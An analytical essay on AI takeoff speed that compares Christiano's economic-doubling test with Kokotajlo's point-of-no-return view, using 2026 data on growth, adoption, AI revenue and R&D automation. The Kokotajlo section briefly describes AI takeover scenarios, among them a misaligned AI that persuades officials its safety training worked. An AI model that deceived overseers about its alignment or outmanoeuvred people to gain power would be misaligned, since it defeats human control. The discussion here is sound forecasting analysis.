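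*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the same difficulty in economic terms. AI might advance steadily for years but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it becomes transformative. Christiano answered in the comments with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI output grows by a fixed factor every year.

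The following figures illustrate that model and are not Christiano's own. Human output stays at 100 units a year. Year 0 is when the first one-year doubling begins.

| Year | AI output, growing threefold | Total output | Growth on previous year | AI output, growing tenfold | Total output | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | | 0.001 | 100.0 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% | 0.01 | 100.0 | 0% |
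| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% | 0.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 1.3 | 101.3 | 1% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 12.5 | 112.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 125 | 225 | 100% |

With threefold growth, total output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of a doubling, in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows by a factor of 2.2 over the equivalent four years, and takeoff is slow. With tenfold growth, output rises by about 13% in the four years, or 26% with growing human output, and takeoff is fast. The boundary is close to threefold growth, as Christiano said.

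The table also shows that a slow takeoff might give little warning. In the threefold case, growth in the first two years is 2% and 7%, which many people would attribute to a good business cycle. Nearly all the change comes in the last two years, so a takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still seem abrupt to someone living through it.

The result changes if people and AI are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. One way to model this is to add a term for what they gain by working together. If A is what AI could produce alone and H is what people could produce alone, let total output be:

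A + H + 2√(AH)

With flat human output and threefold growth in A, total output now quadruples in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff moves from about threefold to about 5.6-fold growth, so tenfold growth is still fast. Complementarity lets AI add a good deal to output while it is still weak, so growth starts earlier and is more spread out.

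If people and AI are so complementary that some essential step still needs a person, adding more AI eventually raises output very little, because that step limits everything else. Output might then jump when a machine takes over the step. Christiano expected people to be contributing only modestly to a process by the time machines replaced them, so replacing them would not cause a jump. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go.

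Christiano thought reality would probably be slower than the simple model, and gave several reasons:

- AI might handle short tasks long before it could handle long ones, which would keep people useful. He put the chance that this alone would guarantee a slow takeoff at perhaps 30%.
- AI progress needs new computers and large experiments as well as researchers, and the supply of equipment would grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers.
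- Investment could not keep rising at its current pace once it reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

However, AI could speed up its own development once it matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions, because most AI systems might work on AI research, while few people do.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30% when he wrote the essay. He raised it to 40–50% in the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Most of that probability was now for cases close to the boundary in his test, and he gave less than 10% to the kind of extreme jump that Yudkowsky expected. He was much more confident that some period of large economic effects would come first.

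### Precedents in economic history

World output has sometimes sped up as abruptly as a fast takeoff would require. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used historical estimates of world output to check whether each doubling came after an earlier one that took at most four times as long. If a doubling took 100 years, for example, it looked for an earlier one that took 400 years or less.

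They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years, which fits the start of agriculture around 9000 BC. In a third case, which came close, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 following a long period without a doubling, but it had already doubled once within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth may have been recovery.

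By Christiano's test, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff, because each faster doubling of world output followed one that was only somewhat slower. The agricultural revolution, the other event used to define transformative AI, instead supports the people who expect a fast takeoff.

It is weak support, however, because the early records are, as AI Impacts says, fairly sparse. To rule out a doubling in the 24,000 years before 10,000 BC, the researchers had to extrapolate from a 15,000-year stretch in which output grew by a third of the amount needed. Estimates of output for dates such as 4000 BC rest largely on guesses about population and an assumption that income per person hardly changed. With data points a thousand years or more apart, the records could easily miss a brief spurt of growth or an earlier, slower doubling.

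Christiano had meant his threshold to be faster than anything in the historical record. After someone pointed him to these cases, he accepted that he was wrong, though he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look milder.

### What would change their minds

Christiano named several outcomes that would count against his view. The clearest is a world that goes in less than four years from ordinary growth to something like a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines that captures a star's energy. Another is a human bottleneck that stops AI from ever doubling the speed of AI research. Earlier signs could include AI products that jump from no value to enormous value, or a modest research budget that produces something worth many times its cost.

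Yudkowsky found it harder to name anything that would show him wrong. Christiano proposed 10% growth in world output in one year, before any catastrophe, as a test. Yudkowsky said this was compatible with his view, but that if the growth clearly came from widespread AI rather than recovery from a pandemic, it would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. A complete doubling of output in four years would be even stronger evidence. But it would not change his belief that everyone dies in the end, and he doubted that people would respond sensibly to the warning.

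They also considered a bet on Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano guessed that its income would reach less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have little right to be surprised if the technology either stagnated for five years or made a huge leap within two. Anthropic says that AI now writes most of its approved code, which fits Christiano's broader forecast that coding assistants would speed up programming well before any catastrophe. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had ruled out few outcomes.

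Around 2023 Christiano tried to quantify such evidence. He supposed that people who expect a fast takeoff think it could begin when general AI systems earn anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a fast takeoff, two of the six steps are ruled out, and the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion, four are ruled out, and the factor is 3.

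A critic objected that current systems might be a different kind of technology from the one that causes takeoff, in which case their revenue would not be evidence about takeoff. Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that earlier systems will not transform the world first. He was right that this implies some upper limit on revenue before takeoff, but the strength of the evidence depends on how high that limit is. Someone who always expected AI to earn hundreds of billions of dollars before takeoff has no reason to change their mind at $100 billion.

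The test also matters for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2030. For takeoff to be slow, a four-year doubling must have started by January 2026. If output grows by 3% in 2026, it would then have to grow by an average of 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Someone who thinks that impossible, but still expects output to double in 2030, is predicting a fast takeoff. But ordinary growth in 2026 would not by itself rule out a slow takeoff, since growth in the threefold example was only 2% in the first of the four years and 7% in the second.

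## How to tell whether society has already changed

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people could lose control of AI years before economic growth picks up, so Christiano's test based on world output might give its result too late. Output figures also leave out much of what people get from AI, especially when it is cheap or free. In 2026, the revenue of the largest AI companies multiplied while growth in the world economy slowed.

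### Output and the point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. He expects it to be a period in which people gradually lose influence, though he often speaks of it as a day. It could come well before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system.

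Faster economic growth and the point of no return both depend on what AI can do, but they may require different abilities and come after different delays. To speed up the world economy, AI has to do the work of many people, so it must be cheaper than they are, and firms need time to design products and build factories. A single system that secretly directed a political faction could cost a million dollars a day to run and still succeed. Conquest can also be quick. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together therefore has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, though he allows that it could come years after growth rises.

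Some of his scenarios involve no fighting. An AI whose safety training had failed might only need to persuade officials that the training had worked, when many respected people already believed it had. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. Persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to govern AI. In all these cases, the economy could look ordinary while people lost control.

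He also described two cases in which Christiano's test misleads. In one, weaker AI is already very profitable and has alarmed everyone, but firms take years to adopt it widely. By the time they do, far more powerful systems exist, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period of 30% growth in between. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had years of warning. In the other, a government and a technology company suddenly build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but the takeoff counts as slow because the AGI is so expensive that the economy speeds up only gradually.

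Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller failures have given people something to learn from.
- The most important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risk.
- Several groups are making progress, so no single project is far ahead.
- The world is already strange and changing fast.

Kokotajlo admitted that his conditions have no precise criteria. Two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether it met them, whereas economists can use published statistics to determine whether Christiano's test has been met.

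### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans from forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and he dates the clear rise in world growth to about 1850. For many peoples outside Europe, the point of no return had passed before the change was visible in world output. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo argued that if the comparison holds, people should expect the equivalent of the colonial conquests before growth noticeably accelerates.

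A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. He used population, which for that era is a rough guide to output:

| Period | Population growth per year, United Kingdom | Population growth per year, world |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.41% |

On these figures, growth was accelerating during the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that world output had sometimes grown faster earlier, for example by 0.47% a year between 1300 and 1350. The commenter thought such spurts were mostly noise, and found it remarkable that growth had averaged 0.14% a year for five centuries, through disasters and recoveries, because that is enough to double a population. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

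Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on such analogies and was unsure what in colonial history would correspond to an AI with the wrong aims. Using world figures is also a problem, because growth rises first in the leading countries and the world average hides the rise. Kokotajlo agreed in the exchange that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure.

Christiano still expected growth to come first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could use one generation of AI to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but did not change his mind.

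The reply is strongest for software, which a company can offer to all its customers on the day it is ready. But quick development removes only the developer's part of the delay, because customers still have to change how they work. Quick development could also bring the more dangerous generation sooner, so the time available for growth might not increase.

### The productivity J-curve

Customers' slowness can even make productivity fall at first. AI is widely seen as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use, like the steam engine or the electric motor. *The Economics of Growth*, a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, describes how such technologies raise output in the long run but first force firms into costly reorganisation, which may initially reduce output, productivity and employment. Measured productivity dips before it climbs, roughly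 in the shape of a J.

Official productivity figures can first understate and then overstate the effect of AI. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees have made something valuable, but statisticians mostly leave new procedures and trained staff out of output. A year later, all 100 are back at their old jobs and produce 120 units a day. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its lowest point, though the firm is only 20% more productive than when it started.

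Flat productivity could mean that firms are still reorganising around AI, as the J-curve describes, or that AI is of little use. People need separate evidence of reorganisation to tell which is true.

### What prices leave out

Statisticians add up different goods by weighting them by price. One critic of Christiano's test pointed out that this can hide enormous progress. A $100 basket might contain $50 of goods that AI can help make and $50 of goods that it can't. If AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. Someone with $100 can buy about 1.8 baskets in the first case and about 2 in the second. Measured output is therefore only 10% higher in the second case, even though the goods AI helps make are a thousand times cheaper than in the first.

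This example assumes that people keep buying both kinds of goods in the same proportions. If they instead kept spending half their income on the cheaper goods, they would buy far more of them, and an index that followed their spending would rise about threefold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The problem is therefore serious for things people soon have enough of, such as routine translations, and much smaller for things they always want more of.

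Free products are an extreme case. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, or about one in seven people in the world. More than a billion of them pay nothing, and output figures include very little of the benefit they get from ChatGPT. The number of users is also a limited measure, because it counts someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday the same as someone who relies on ChatGPT all day at work.

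### World growth in 2026

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after growing by 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). These rates are close to the recent average and well below the 5% that Davidson suggested as a starting point for AI's large effects. The IMF also expects no acceleration in the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, where it forecasts growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

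The global growth figure reflects two opposing shocks. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), war in the Middle East raised oil prices by about 41% and slowed growth, while AI investment partly offset the slowdown. Without the war, growth might have looked stronger, and some people would have credited AI.

Even then, AI's contribution would have come largely from what companies spend on it. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports the IMF's warning that money is going into chips, data centres and power stations before any widespread improvement in productivity. Taiwan, a major supplier of AI hardware, shows how large the effect of this spending can be. The IMF expects its economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, a rate that would double its output in about seven years. If the world economy grew at that rate,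 it would be on course for the eight-year doubling that Christiano expected early in a slow takeoff. But Taiwan's boom depends on other countries' expectations about AI, and it could end if those expectations proved wrong.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The survey counts a business that asked a chatbot to improve one letter the same as one that automated its accounts.

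Changes in the question make comparisons over longer periods risky. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes that September. Under the broader wording, the share was around 30% by February 2026 and nearly 41% by October. Anyone who compared 12% with 41% would mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in society. In October 2026 the bureau reworded the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have had little effect.

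Surveys of AI's effects suggest much less change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, a much higher share than in the Census Bureau's survey, probably partly because the bureau's survey covers a two-week window and includes many very small businesses. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

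That survey appeared early in 2026, before much of the year's growth in AI revenue. A Goldman Sachs survey from August 2026 is more recent, but it covers only 2,473 small-business owners who had attended the bank's training programme, so they may be unusually keen on new methods. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 56% in 2024. Only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of it, while 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

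The Goldman Sachs figures fit the early part of a J-curve, in which firms buy the tools first and reorganise later. Among users, 42% now apply AI to financial analysis and planning, up from 18% two years earlier, so its role does seem to be deepening. But 93% of users also reported a positive effect on their business, mostly from saved time, and they would give the same answers if AI only sped up small tasks and never led to reorganisation.

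Neither survey is good at detecting effects on particular groups of workers. A firm that stops hiring trainees but dismisses nobody may report no change, and job losses in one occupation may not show up in an average across thousands of firms. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and said that some of it was already visible. The IMF estimates that AI will eventually affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, including both jobs it improves and jobs it eliminates.

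### AI revenue and the toy model

AI companies' revenue has changed more than any other measure. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was nearly $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Kitson, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

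In Christiano's toy model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year, or about 5.6-fold if people and AI are complements. Anthropic's growth over the past year was far above both thresholds, and OpenAI's was close to the lower one.

More recent figures cover shorter periods. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects its current pace over a year, as $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. OpenAI had expected about $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). But unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) said it ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. The last column of this table shows how large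 each change would be if it continued for a full year.

| Company | Period | Growth factor | Equivalent over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.47 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | End of September to end of October 2026 | 1.14 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | nearly 3 | nearly 3 |
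| OpenAI | Second to third quarter of 2026 | nearly 1.5 | about 5 |
| OpenAI | End of September to end of November 2026 | 1 | 1 |

Either company can grow by taking customers from the other, so their combined revenue is a better guide. It was about $27 billion in the third quarter, between five and six times as much as a year earlier. The total is approximate because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

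Combined growth is therefore well above the threefold boundary and close to the higher one. This is only weak evidence of a fast takeoff. The toy model's result depends on growth in the last few years before world output first doubles within a year, when AI already produces a noticeable share of that output. At the third-quarter pace, the two companies earn about $108 billion a year, which is roughly 2% of the $5 trillion that Davidson would call significant and about a thousandth of world output. If that amount tripled every year, it would take more than six years to match today's world output. Very high growth rates are common for new products and rarely last. Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

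The same total also supports Christiano's side, since he roughly estimated that reaching $100 billion a year without a fast takeoff would triple the odds of a slow one.

Revenue also differs from the quantity in the model, which is everything AI produces. If a customer pays $1,000 for work worth $10,000, the AI company records only the $1,000. If the customer cancels an older software subscription to pay for it, some of the new revenue replaces revenue from the older software. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, so its systems could have done more work in October and November even though its revenue was flat.

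A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that the share prices of AI companies might give earlier warning than output, since investors try to anticipate profits. He agreed that they were a significantly better measure, though not a great one. Anthropic's first public sale of shares raised $81 billion, the most in history. The share price fell below its starting level and later rose to 45% above it. Investors evidently expect large profits, but these swings suggest they are unsure how large.

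### Why the measures disagree

The number of people and firms using AI has risen quickly, as has their spending on it. World economic growth has not risen, and few firms report that AI has made them more productive or changed how many people they employ. These findings are compatible because a billion people can use AI while each uses it for only a small part of the working week.

Aggregate figures also average over very different firms and countries, so a deep change in a small part of the economy can leave the total almost unchanged. Firms with at least 250 employees are almost twice as likely to use AI as those with five to nine. Taiwan's growth rate is more than three times the world's. If the one executive in ten who reported some effect had seen productivity rise by 10%, and their firms were of average size, productivity across all the firms would be up by only 1%.

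The J-curve and the price-index problem are both reasons to think there may be more change than the output figures show, but neither shows how much more. Kokotajlo's argument is a reason to watch politics and security separately instead of assuming that a hidden boom is under way.

Even the gains that executives expect from AI would barely register in world output. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predicted, on average, that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. An extra 0.8% of output over three years is less than 0.3% a year, which is smaller than the difference between world growth in 2025 and the IMF's forecast for 2026.

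## Which changes come first

World growth figures don't show how unevenly AI has spread. The order in which AI changes things may matter as much as the speed. An early change can shift power, give people new tools or alter what voters think of AI, any of which affects how well a society copes with the next change. In December 2025 Forethought argued that people preparing for advanced AI would learn at least as much from studying this order as from studying the likely date of AGI. Lizka, one of the article's co-authors, wrote that most preparation could be nearly worthless if it assumes AGI will arrive in a world otherwise like today's.

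### Three paths

On the silent path, AGI and the intelligence explosion arrive while governments and companies still work much as they do now. The most useful preparation is for the explosion itself. Forethought suggests learning to automate much of the research on making later AI safe, and perhaps planning a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Plans for mass unemployment or new weapons would mostly be wasted effort, because superintelligent systems could take over those problems. This assumes the systems are safe, so making them safe is almost the whole task on this path.

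In the turbocharged economy scenario, AGI takes longer to arrive. As AI spreads through many industries, people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents about as capable as human workers. Many workers lose their jobs while a few owners become extremely rich. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, and an intelligence explosion begins only later.

By then AI is a major political issue, and different groups may hold power. Safety plans that need strong political will, and look unrealistic now, might become feasible. People would also need contingency plans for governments that can't keep up with private companies, or that a small group has captured. Forethought adds that knowing how to use huge amounts of automated mental work well would be especially important. A plan that depended on the support of particular ministers, or on the public ignoring AI, would lose most of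 its value.

In Forethought's third path, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background like a spam filter. A town deciding whether to build a flood barrier might start from a forecast that residents, insurers and builders already trust. By the time AGI arrives, people with the right systems understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large groups can reach agreements that would now fail. In that case, it would make sense to draft ambitious agreements early, even if nobody could negotiate them yet, and to develop ways of testing which AI tools deserve trust. Plans that rely on today's ways of reaching collective decisions would become less useful.

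AI assistants could also mislead the people who rely on them. A commenter on Lizka's post warned that even if the tools are accurate, a government that got them first could use its superior foresight to make its power permanent, perhaps without the public ever learning that the tools existed. Lizka agreed that it matters who gets access, as well as how the tools work. Another commenter noted that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that doesn't, which helps defenders, but they can only check proposals they can see.

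The paths can overlap, since several changes may build up at once. One reader of Forethought's article suggested watching for AI agents that negotiate and sign contracts on people's behalf. Such agents would change both the economy and how people coordinate, so they would be hard to assign to a single path.

### Planning for an unchanged world

Many people who work on AI risk would rather focus on AGI than on the changes that come before it. Forethought regards this as an implicit bet on something close to the silent path and responds to two arguments for it.

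Forethought disputes the argument that AGI will come too quickly for weaker AI to change much. It says that current systems already seem close to ones that could power important changes, and that technologies rarely improve in large jumps. It accepts that adoption takes time but thinks people can still adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. New AI tools can reach people through software they already use, and an AI assistant might choose and install the tools for them. Some tools can have wide effects with few users. If journalists consulted an automated forecaster, for example, millions of readers would see its predictions.

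Like Christiano's argument, this reply leaves open how much time weaker AI would have to change society. Forethought's examples of fast adoption include smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation, which went from niche to widespread in less than a decade. That is fast enough to change society before AGI if AGI is ten years away, but probably too slow if it is three. The order of changes therefore depends on when AGI arrives, and people who expect it soon have more reason to expect the silent path.

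The other argument is that work on the silent path has extra leverage, meaning that a given amount of work makes more difference. Few people would be working on AI risk in a world that AI had barely changed, the stakes would be extreme, and planners could predict the circumstances fairly well because they would resemble today's. Forethought replies that work on the other paths has extra leverage too. It also finds many of the proposed interventions for the silent path underwhelming, though it calls this a subjective judgement.

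The leverage argument can hold even if the silent path is unlikely. If the silent path has a 20% chance and the other paths together have 80%, work on the silent path is still the better choice as long as an hour of it would do more than four times as much good there as an hour of other work would do on the other paths. Forethought doesn't estimate that ratio, so its answer depends on its low opinion of the available interventions.

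Forethought also argues that people should work on the early changes now because only they can, whereas people working on the later changes will have AI to help them. This is a good reason to work on early changes if there will be any. But on the silent path, nobody gets a later chance to prepare for the explosion with AI's help.

In 2022 Karnofsky made the best case for assuming an unchanged world. He proposed "nearcasting", or answering strategic questions as if transformative AI would arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. His example is an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year, using methods like those AI companies already use. Magma can delay by 6 to 24 months for safety without worrying that a competitor will release a similar system first, and analysts can ask what it should do with that time.

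Karnofsky thought the world would probably change more before transformative AI arrived than nearcasting assumes, but he saw several advantages in the exercise. A few momentous decisions are easier to analyse than a long series of small ones, such as whether to release the year's twentieth slightly more dangerous system. Analysts can start from the simple case and then ask how a changed world would alter their answers. They can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their conclusions shift. His most important reason was that if transformative AI comes soon, the world will have had little time to change and people will have little time to react, so preparing in advance is most valuable in the cases nearcasting describes.

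Forethought worries that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. Karnofsky said he began there partly for that reason. The two positions are compatible as long as somebody goes on to study the changed worlds, and Forethought complains that few people have. Even with the world held fixed, two people who later worked through Karnofsky's scenario disagreed about the chance that Magma would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe, putting it at 25% and 56%.

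Events at OpenAI in August 2026 suggest that a slowdown is also harder to arrange than Magma's simple delay implies. After early evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required staff to run it in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training work the company analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. An agreement that restricted only the most advanced models might therefore leave most AI research running.

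### Research first or the economy first

The silent path requires AI companies to automate much of their own research before other industries automate their work. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues for the opposite order in its 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Forethought cites the article as a case for roughly the turbocharged path.

Epoch AI's argument starts from the small share of economic growth that comes directly from research and development. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research roughly the same, together about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more and better equipment. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI companies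 could earn far more by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

AI companies might still automate research first if it is easier, even if shops and offices would pay more in total. Epoch AI therefore also argues that research is hard to automate, because research jobs involve many kinds of work. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. AI that could do all of this could already do many jobs that are more routine, so several waves of automation would displace workers and change public opinion before AI transformed science.

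This argument is much stronger for medicine than for AI research, which people do mostly at a computer. One critic gave several other reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the AI is expensive to run.
- Research depends on its best ideas more than on avoiding mistakes, so an AI that is often wrong and occasionally brilliant would be more useful in a laboratory than in an operating theatre.
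- Few regulations require a person to do the work.
- AI companies understand AI research better than any other job and own detailed records of how their staff do it.

The critic also thought automating research could matter more strategically, even if automating ordinary work added more to growth. A country that automated research on chips, weapons and computer security would gain more power than one that automated its shops.

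A second dispute is whether automated AI research would lead to a self-sustaining explosion in software progress. Epoch AI thinks this would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only thing needed. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most researchers might end up waiting to run their experiments.

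How soon that happens depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1 or more, adding researchers can keep raising output with the same chips, but if it is below 1, the chips limit how far output can rise. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. If 0.7 also applied to AI research, and the two inputs began with equal weight in the standard formula, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research output at most about fivefold.

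Epoch AI concludes that an explosion from software alone is unlikely, but acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research. A fivefold speedup would still fit five years of research into one. The ceiling might rule out unlimited acceleration but still allow a very large change inside AI companies before the rest of the economy catches up.

Much of Epoch AI's argument about which changes come first concerns full automation, but partial automation might speed up research well before that. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had likewise missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the work. METR also thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

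### AI research inside the companies in 2026

Anthropic has since published a more detailed measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates research tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% that Anthropic reported for August is the share at level 4. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and that none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

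Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal documents and Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figures.

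Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% of work that AI leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The slowest remaining step soon limits the overall speed. The Decoder reports that at Anthropic this step is now human review of code.

METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty, which would mean AI makes progress roughly 1.8 times as fast. For this to fit the index, the other 74% of the work would also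 have to go about a third faster, so much of the gain probably comes from AI helping people rather than replacing them.

This estimate is the best evidence that AI research is changing ahead of the wider economy, since it came from an outside organisation and most firms still report little effect on productivity. It also counts against Epoch AI's expectation that progress would come mainly from more computing power, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. But it doesn't refute Epoch AI's claim that full automation of research will come late, as METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

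In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. That September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had one. The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

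The word "intern" suggests more independence than the figures support. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. The research department's agents together ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, but running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent can spend hours on an approach that fails. Staff ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI cautions that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

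Later OpenAI figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show how uneven the agents' abilities are. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Epoch AI's point about the variety of tasks in a research job therefore applies to AI research too, even though little of that work is physical.

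The cost of the agents supports the critic's point about salaries. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days that comes to at least $150,000, which is more than most office workers earn. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, but another firm would struggle to justify spending that much on agents for a clerk. OpenAI's researchers were also increasing their use of agents faster than its other teams were.

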